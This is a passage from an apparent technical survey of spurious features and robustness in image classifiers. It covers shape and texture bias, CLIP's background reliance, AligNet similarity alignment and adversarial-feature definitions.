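where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero only if the three answers agree.

They first trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections of digits. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 72.9%, compared with 55.7% for their own implementation of PAR. Most of the gain probably came from colour, because using 1 × 1 windows alone, on only a tenth of the training images, raised the average to 69.2%. The 72.9% figure is somewhat optimistic, since they chose the window sizes and λ using accuracy on the same four test collections.

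They kept the resulting value, λ = 10, for ImageNet, where they trained AlexNet from scratch and tested it on ImageNet-Sketch:

| AlexNet trained with | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| Random convolutions | 18.1% | 48.2% |
| Random convolutions, blended | 16.9% | 54.9% |

An AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 17.6%, so random weights worked about as well as tens of thousands of paintings. On the sketches in PACS, the blended version raised accuracy from 55.3% to 69.7% without the consistency penalty and to 72.0% with it. But the penalty lowered accuracy on PACS photos, which was 86.8% with ordinary training, 86.6% with blending alone and 81.8% with blending and the penalty. PAR reached 55.8% on sketches in this comparison, hardly more than ordinary training, which strengthens the doubt about its original gain on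 PACS.

Using random convolutions in both the ImageNet training and the fine-tuning on PACS gave 76.1% accuracy on sketches. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness can carry over from one task to the next. They also warn that the method may hurt when texture separates the classes, as with similar species.

The shape-bias scores are harder to interpret. The blended version had the higher shape bias but did worse on sketches. The plain AlexNet scored 25.4%, while the AlexNet that Geirhos and colleagues tested had scored 42.9%. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have very different scores depending on how they were trained.

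### Does shape bias cause the robustness?

Training on restyled images increases both shape bias and robustness to image damage. The shape bias might cause the robustness, or the variety of styles might cause both. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separates these explanations using edge maps, which are white-on-black outlines that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's shape and discard its texture, but they all share one style. If shape bias produces robustness, training on edge maps should make a model more robust.

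The researchers trained ResNet18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained on one kind of altered image for 75 passes through the data, then on altered images and ordinary photographs together for another 75. Every network classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly. The table shows their answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and their average accuracy across the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

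| Training images | Chose the shape | Chose the texture | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network classify images by shape about four times as often, but its accuracy on damaged photographs fell by 2.7 points. All four networks trained on stylised images were more robust than the two that were not. Among those four, the more often a network classified by shape, the less robust it was.

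The networks trained on edge maps may have done worse because edge maps leave out much of what a photograph contains, rather than because shape bias is harmful. But the experiment does show that a large increase in shape bias is not enough to make a network robust to this kind of damage. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong augmentation, varying the images widely while keeping them fairly close to real photographs. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, which fits that account. The main pattern also held for larger networks. With ResNet50, accuracy on damaged photographs was 58.0% after ordinary training, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylised photographs.

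They also checked shape bias by cutting images into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces. On images that all the networks recognised when intact, the ordinary network got 67.2% right, the stylised one 38.5% and the edge-map one 34.1%. The stylised network therefore depended more on the arrangement of the parts, contrary to what *The Shape of Events* found for a similar kind of training. When they repeated the test with 200 classes, the ordinary network got 45.7% right and the stylised one 17.7%.

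Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already compute shape features but give them little weight. They froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and retrained only the scale and offset numbers in its normalisation layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. After retraining on stylised images, the network chose the shape in 130 of 400 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, up from 63. Retraining the same numbers on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. These results help explain how the network works, but using the method as a remedy would require knowing in advance how the images would be degraded.

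The conclusion also applies only to damage such as noise and blur. When the test images were edge maps, the network trained on photographs was 18.5% accurate, the one trained on stylised images 48.6% and the one trained on edge maps 77.9%. The last network's lead is expected because it was trained on such images, but it shows that the value of learning outlines depends on what the new data look like.

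Some researchers still train for shape in order to gain robustness. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried two additions to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first makes a blurred copy x′ of a layer's input x and penalises the mean squared difference (MSE) between the layer's responses to the two:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.2 · MSE(Conv(x), Conv(x′)),

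with the penalty summed over the first three convolutional layers. The reasoning is that blurring removes texture and leaves the broad shape, so responses that survive blurring should reflect shape. The second addition, a *supervised contrastive* loss, trains the network to give images of the same class similar internal representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones.

Across 19 kinds of damage at five strengths, average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with the blurring term and to 69.1% with the contrastive term. The blurring term raised accuracy on blurred images from 70.9% to 72.8% but lowered it on noisy ones from 51.5% to 49.6%. Training with blur would be expected to have these effects whether or not shape bias changed. The contrastive term improved accuracy on undamaged images by 1.4 points and on damaged ones by only 0.8, so the gap between them grew. Ranabhat and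 colleagues did not measure shape bias, and they acknowledge that the contrastive term could also encourage a network to use backgrounds that often accompany a class.

### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues question whether ordinary networks had a texture bias in the first place. They argue that a network can follow only one cue in a cue-conflict picture, and may follow the more conspicuous one even if removing that cue from a normal photograph would hardly reduce its accuracy. The test also cannot detect reliance on colour, because its only cues are shape and texture. They also make three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built the test.

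First, the textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. In the crowd of bottles, for example, a network may answer "bottle" because it recognised the outline of a single bottle, and the test would count this as a texture answer.

They also object that the texture covers the whole picture, while the shape is only where the object is. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all locations, so the texture has an advantage. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had cut textures to fit an object's silhouette and left the surroundings white. The networks' texture bias became less pronounced, as expected if the objection is right, though Geirhos and colleagues considered those pictures harder to interpret because they separate texture and shape less cleanly.

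The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape. This could exaggerate the difference between people and networks, but it cannot explain the networks' answers.

### Taking away one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with *suppression*: weaken one feature in a normal photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and chose most of them because a ResNet50 classified them with high confidence. Each photograph came in five versions:

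- the original;
- cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, which breaks up the overall outline (*global shape*);
- cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which also breaks up the outlines of parts (*local shape*);
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so removes fine texture while keeping strong edges;
- converted to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". Written names avoid the problem with the icons. The table shows accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

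| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network for phones | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
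| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, but they kept 76%.

Modern training raised the ResNet50 figure from 28% to 62% with no change in architecture. It used 600 passes through the data instead of 100, and much heavier augmentation. Some of that augmentation erases parts of an image or pastes in parts of another, and Burgert and colleagues mention the possibility that this may have given the network practice with broken-up pictures somewhat like the shuffled ones. MobileNetV3 also trained for 600 passes with augmentation and kept only 22%, so longer, more varied training does not always help.

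The comparison between 80% and 28% is imperfect because the two alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Removing more texture would presumably have lowered accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the pieces meet, so they ran a control experiment that added only those lines to intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, ResNet50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling. The lines therefore explain up to half of the loss, although they also interrupt some of the object's own edges.

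The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues had claimed that networks use local texture instead of *global* shape, and the basic ResNet50 lost slightly more from the mild removal of texture than from the removal of global shape. Both sets of results indicate that a network with basic training relies mostly on local information. The remaining dispute is mainly about what to call that information, since a short curve from the edge of a bottle counts as texture in the cue-conflict test and as local shape in the suppression test. Relying on either would be a problem for someone who wants a network to use the whole object.

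### Colour in medicine, texture from above

Restyling and random convolutions are both based on the assumption that texture is the feature to remove. To test how widely this assumption holds, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 separately on 15 datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images, then suppressed one feature at a time.

The differences between fields mentioned in connection with PAR come from this experiment. The medical models relied on colour, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour. The models for images taken from above probably relied on texture because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns and have no characteristic outline. These models also lost accuracy without colour.

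How much a network relies on each feature varies between classes, even within ImageNet. In 88% of its 1,000 classes, the network relied more on local shape than on texture, but classes such as zebra, spider's web and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape. Models for satellite and aerial images relied somewhat more on shape if they had first been trained on ImageNet, and in some cases they lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was suppressed.

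We therefore can't use a fixed ranking of shape, texture and colour to choose what a training method should remove. A model's reliance on a feature also doesn't show whether the feature is a core one. A network that uses colour to classify tissue may have learned a sign of disease, or it may have learned how one laboratory stains its slides. Randomising the colour would harm the network in the first case and help it in the second, so someone who knows how the slides were made needs to decide whether to do it.

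## Adding human supervision through captions and similarity judgements

PAR, random convolutions and restyled photographs all start from a feature that researchers want to remove. Researchers can also give the model more information about what people see in pictures. CLIP, the network that came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, learned from captions. AligNet, a 2025 method, adds people's judgements about which objects are alike. Both kinds of supervision could give a model features that are high-level in the sense of abstract, without anyone having to name a spurious feature.

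### Matching images to captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each.

They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but this was inefficient because people write very different things about similar pictures. Predicting only which words occur, in any order, was three times as efficient for learning to recognise ImageNet's classes. Predicting which caption in a batch belongs to which image made training four times as efficient again. They used this last task to train CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

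CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each output a vector. For a batch of N image-caption pairs, training works as follows:

1. The image encoder turns each image i into a vector uᵢ of length 1, and the text encoder turns each caption j into a vector vⱼ of length 1.
2. The program computes the similarity sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ for all N × N combinations. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
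3. For each image, the loss is −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ], which is small if the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others.
4. The program computes the same kind of loss for each caption, comparing it with all N images, and averages the two losses.

The *temperature* τ determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. It starts at 0.07, so a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets exp(0.1/0.07) ≈ 4.2 times the probability. Training can lower τ to 0.01, where the same difference gives a factor of about 22,000. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

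To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a sea turtle" and "a photo of a tortoise" and picks the most similar text. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of that network's 1.28 million training photographs.

This method learns from whatever people chose to write about their pictures. Their captions name animals and objects but also beaches and gardens, and the loss treats both the same way. If a batch contains two pictures of tortoises, one captioned as on a road and the other as in a pond, CLIP has to represent the background to match each picture to its caption. The training task can therefore reward the same features that PAR's designers wanted to suppress.

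### Smaller losses on shifted test sets

CLIP nevertheless lost much less accuracy than earlier networks on several test sets that differ from ImageNet. They include ImageNet-Sketch and four others:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of ImageNet's test photographs, with small differences in the crowdsourcing.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
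- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) quotes figures from a survey that compared training methods on one architecture, ViT-B/16. This mid-sized transformer divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

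| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary supervised training | Accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| ObjectNet | 20.8% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 32.8% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 11.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP was 7 points worse on ImageNet but much better on the last three test sets. It probably did better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes.

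Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted test sets too, so comparing raw accuracies can be misleading. Researchers therefore use *effective robustness*, which measures how far a model exceeds the accuracy that its ImageNet score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

Here β is a curve fitted to many ordinary ImageNet models. Most of these models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while CLIP models score about 6 points lower. If an ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet gets 63% on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy gets about 69%, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

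### Was it the language or the data?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the texts used for classification, and the contrastive loss. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

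To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. The text included the class name for 94% of the photographs. They then trained one network on the photographs and text with CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The network trained with text was less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% compared with 48.7%), but both had about the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models. When they started from CLIP's trained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

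Fang and colleagues next kept the varied images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million Flickr photographs with English text. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. The team first trained a network on the photographs alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar vectors. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million photographs whose text matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on these as ordinary labelled examples. The resulting network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions got 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

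They also tried over a hundred combinations of classification texts, including some with random words around the class name. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but they lowered accuracy so much that mixing random guesses into the model's answers would have had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps indirectly. Captions allow training on a wide range of pictures without paying people to classify each one.

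The evidence against language as a direct cause is strong for the datasets tested, since the captions made no difference when the photographs were the same. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways and the experiments did not vary diversity alone. The YFCC models were also only about half as accurate as the CLIP model in the table above, and no one outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on that model's private training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), a later paper, still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as open.

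### CLIP still uses backgrounds

More varied data should weaken the link between an animal and its usual surroundings, but turtles will probably be in the sea in most photographs on the internet too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy at telling water birds from land birds on Waterbirds, a test set that shows both kinds of bird on both land and water. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water.

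According to *SwordBench* (2026), the 2024 test set CounterAnimal contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon backgrounds, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP makes more mistakes on the photographs with uncommon backgrounds, which looks like evidence that it relies on the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute this interpretation. In their tests, CLIP with the ViT-B/16 architecture misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. To find out why, they grouped similar patches of each photograph and removed each group in turn from what the network could use. The groups that had supported the prediction were those whose removal most reduced the similarity between the image and the predicted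 label. They then used a program that outlines objects to determine whether this support came mainly from the animal or the background.

By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.23% of errors on common backgrounds and 7.26% on uncommon ones. Since there were more errors on uncommon backgrounds, errors due to the background rose from about 2.0% of photographs with common backgrounds to 3.4% of those with uncommon ones. This increase accounts for only about a tenth of the difference in accuracy. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and the animals on uncommon backgrounds often differed in pose or size as well.

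But their method may miss part of the background's influence. It identifies what supported the wrong answer, but an uncommon background can also cause an error by removing support for the right one. If a photo of a polar bear has no snow, a network may have too little evidence for "polar bear" and predict another species of bear because of the animal's shape. The method would then attribute the error to the animal.

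Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test set, COVAR, which allows a more direct comparison. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, giving 33,000 images. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

Their patch method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images (about 7.5% of all images) to the background. This is hard to reconcile with a 24-point drop if only the background changed. Either the method misses many background errors, as in the polar bear example, or the editing model also damaged the objects. The paper's main text does not describe a control in which the editing model redraws the original background, so the 24 points are best read as an upper estimate of the background's effect.

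Larger or newer models of this kind still have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 variants, including several that other groups had trained on billions of captioned images. Accuracy on the changed backgrounds ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, one of the original CLIP models, to 65.2% for the best variant, a much larger network trained on a filtered dataset. The background accounted for 14.0% of ViT-B/32's errors and 15.9% of the best variant's. When the objects were also smaller, the best variant's accuracy fell to 39.3% and the background's share of its errors rose to 30.4%.

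Agarwal and colleagues suggest that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background, but the support for this is thin. Among ViT-L/14 models, the background accounted for 15.7% of errors with one selected dataset and between 16.9% and 17.1% with two others. Among ViT-B/32 models, it accounted for 23.6% with the selected dataset but only 14.0% with OpenAI's.

*From What to How* (2025) reports somewhat more favourable results for scale. CLIP models resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions were better at telling true examples of a class from misleading ones. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a larger model can make fewer errors in total while the background causes the same share of them. The paper also found failures that come from learning through language. CLIP models confused the two meanings of "crane",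 the bird and the machine, and words printed in a picture misled them.

### Odd-one-out judgements

Captions describe the things in a picture but rarely what those things resemble. A network can learn hundreds of classes without learning that lizards have more in common with dogs than with leaves. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels gave lizards vectors close to those of some plants and fruits, which have similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

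The *odd-one-out* task measures such differences. A person or a model sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

A model answers by comparing the similarities of the three pairs. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between pictures i and j, the probability that i and j belong together, which makes k the odd one out, is

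p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

In an invented example, a lizard and a fern have a similarity of 3, the lizard and a dog 1, and the fern and the dog 0.5. The probabilities are then 82%, 11% and 7%, so the model most likely picks the dog as the odd one out. Most people would presumably pick the fern. To correct the model, training has to move the lizard's vector closer to the dog's and away from the fern's.

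### From human judgements to a new student

People had already made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the pictures in THINGS, a dataset with one picture for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Training a large network directly on so few pictures makes it overfit. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it, the networks usually became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example per class. They therefore developed AligNet, which adjusts one model using the judgements and then uses that model to train others.

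**Adjusting the teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, like CLIP. The researchers left the network unchanged and added a linear adjustment of its output vectors, x′ = Wx + b. They chose W and b to make the teacher's odd-one-out probabilities match people's, including their uncertainty. A penalty, λ‖W − wI‖², keeps W close to a simple rescaling, where I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. Pictures that were close neighbours before the adjustment therefore tend to stay close. On THINGS, the teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits the achievable score to about 66.7%.

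The researchers used the adjusted teacher to compute a vector for every photograph in ImageNet's training set, then used a standard clustering program to group the photographs by their vectors. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. This step needed no ImageNet labels and no further human judgements.

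**Training the student.** The student is any pretrained vision network. Training adjusts all its parameters θ to minimise

average of KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ are its parameters before this training. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher in the invented example gives lizard and dog 80%, lizard and fern 15%, and fern and dog 5%, the divergence is 1.31, and it would be 0 if the student agreed exactly. The second term discourages the student from losing what it already knows.

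After this training, pictures from the same category tended to move closer together, and pictures from very different categories moved apart. In the ViT-B, pictures of lizards ended up near pictures of other animals.

### Agreement with people at three levels

To test on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited participants online and kept the data from 473 of them. Five people judged each triplet of pictures. Coarse triplets showed pictures from three different categories, fine triplets showed three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets showed two pictures from one category and one from another.

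The gains were largest on coarse triplets. The table shows how often each student agreed with the majority of people on these triplets. It includes a control in which the students learned from a SigLIP teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements.

| Student | Before | Taught by the unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
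| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP, trained to match captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1, trained on images alone | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 61.9% of the time. The students could exceed this figure because the test scored them against a majority, which is more consistent than any one person.

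Every student did better with the adjusted teacher than in the control, so the human judgements helped. But about two thirds of the ViT-B's improvement came from copying a stronger model that had learned from captions. For the SigLIP student, which already came from the same family as the teacher, most of the improvement came from the human judgements.

On fine triplets, every student improved except DINOv1, which stayed at 62.9%. On class-boundary triplets, the ViTs trained on labels were already close to the level of agreement among people.

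### One example per class, new breeds and ImageNet-A

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new arrangement of categories helps with classification. In each test, they kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output vectors.

With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student model and dataset. The datasets included flowers, birds and scenes. On pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier value. A better arrangement of categories would explain such gains, because a single lizard is a poor example of "animal" if the network's vectors for lizards lie near those for plants.

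The BREEDS benchmarks test a distribution shift in which the classes stay the same but their members change. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every student on all four benchmarks, and the weakest students gained the most. But BREEDS consists of ImageNet classes, and the AligNet triplets came from all of ImageNet, so the students had already learned from the teacher that poodles resemble Dalmatians. The result shows that they could use this knowledge, but not how they would handle a kind of dog that was absent from the triplets.

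Results from a network trained only on AligNet, starting from random parameters, support this reading. The network did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four benchmarks. But with one labelled example per ImageNet class, its accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP. The triplets therefore seem to teach broad categories much better than the details needed to tell 1,000 classes apart.

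Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. Gains were smaller on damaged photographs (1.8 points) and ImageNet-R (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. The effect on the shifted versions of ImageNet was negligible or negative for SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, so AligNet may help less as pretrained models improve.

The gains on ImageNet-A are also small next to the effect of the pretraining data. With AligNet, the ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels reached 15.2% and SigLIP reached 37%, while the survey's figure for CLIP without such adjustment was 50%. The evaluations differed, so this comparison is rough.

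### What the human judgements add to robustness

An improvement after AligNet could come from the human judgements, the teacher's knowledge, or the choice of triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues separated these effects in classification with one example per class. Students of the unadjusted teacher gained almost as much as students of the adjusted one, so most of the benefit came from the teacher and the training procedure. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement, and the choice of triplets mattered more than they did. Random triplets gave consistently and substantially worse results, while triplets based on ImageNet's labels worked as well as those based on clusters.

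The published gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A compare AligNet students with the original networks, so they do not separate the effect of the human judgements from other causes. AligNet also consistently improved the teacher's own network on BREEDS, which suggests that the human judgements contributed, since a model cannot gain knowledge by copying itself. But the triplets and the additional training could also have produced some of this gain.

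None of these tests shows which features the students stopped using. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which can happen because of a misleading background, an unusual angle or a partly hidden object. A student that does better on them may rely less on backgrounds, or it may recognise animals better. Comparing students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers on images with changed backgrounds could distinguish between these explanations.

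Similarity judgements also contain no information about the task the model will be used for. The instructions for the new test let participants base their choice on meaning or appearance. Shown a sea turtle, a dolphin and a tortoise, one person might leave out the dolphin because it has no shell, and another might leave out the tortoise because it lives on land. Both answers are reasonable, but the second groups animals because they live in the sea, which a classifier for turtles and tortoises should not do.

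## Formal definitions of features and of spuriousness

The methods described so far act on something their designers chose, such as small patches, texture or similarity judgements. A general definition of a spurious feature might make this choice unnecessary, because a penalty could then apply the same formula to any dataset. Researchers have proposed several definitions, but most require information beyond the inputs and labels, and they conflict even on simple cases such as the word "not".

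### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a very general definition of a feature. They wanted to explain *adversarial examples*, inputs with changes so small that people barely notice them, but which make a network answer wrongly. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if

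E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

and *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above 0, if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

E is the average over the data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes that an imagined adversary may make to x. A feature is *non-robust* if it is useful but the adversary can destroy or reverse its link to the label.

In the invented tortoise photographs, let y be +1 for turtles, and let the background feature be +1 for sea and −1 for land. The feature matches the label in 95% of photographs, so E[y · f(x)] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. For the shape rule, the average is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Suppose the adversary can change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. That is too little to turn sea into land, so the background's average stays at 0.90 and the feature is robust. Suppose also that one camera took most of the turtle pictures and left a faint pattern in them. The adversary could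 make this pattern disagree with the label in every photograph, which would bring its average to −1, so the feature is non-robust. The definition therefore separates conspicuous features from faint ones, and a robust feature such as the sea background can still be spurious.

To show that networks learn faint features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It was 63.3% accurate when they chose the new classes at random. When they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible features were misleading, it was still 43.7% accurate. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training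 gave 95.3%.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found something similar without an adversary. Networks trained and tested on only the finest detail of ImageNet photographs, which people can barely see, were more than 50% accurate. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes some adversarial examples to blind spots in a particular network's weights rather than to faint features, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

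### Adversarial training as a general penalty

ERM makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. *Adversarial training* instead minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of loss(x + δ, y) ].

If the adversary may also leave the input unchanged, this is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

loss(x, y) + [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) − loss(x, y) ].

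The part in brackets is never negative, and it is large when the model relies on something the adversary can change. In practice, a program looks for the worst δ by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the altered input, without anyone having to name a feature.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out what this penalty favours in a linear model, which predicts a number Y as the weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩ of its input features. With squared error and an adversary whose change has size ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the worst-case loss is

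( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The adversary's effect therefore depends on the size of the weights θ, and p determines how to measure that size. Suppose that the input contains a core feature and a spurious one that is an exact copy of it in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, and (0.5, 0.5) use both. They give the same predictions, but the penalty can differ:

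| Limit on the adversary | Size of the weights (1, 0) | Size of the weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (p = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes (p = 2) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change (p = ∞) | 1 | 1 |

In the first two cases, the model does better if it also uses the spurious feature, because the adversary must then split its budget between two features. In the third, the adversary can change both features by the full amount, so using the copy gains nothing. But if the copy's values were three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the copy alone would give the same predictions, and the size of the weights would fall from 1 to 0.33.

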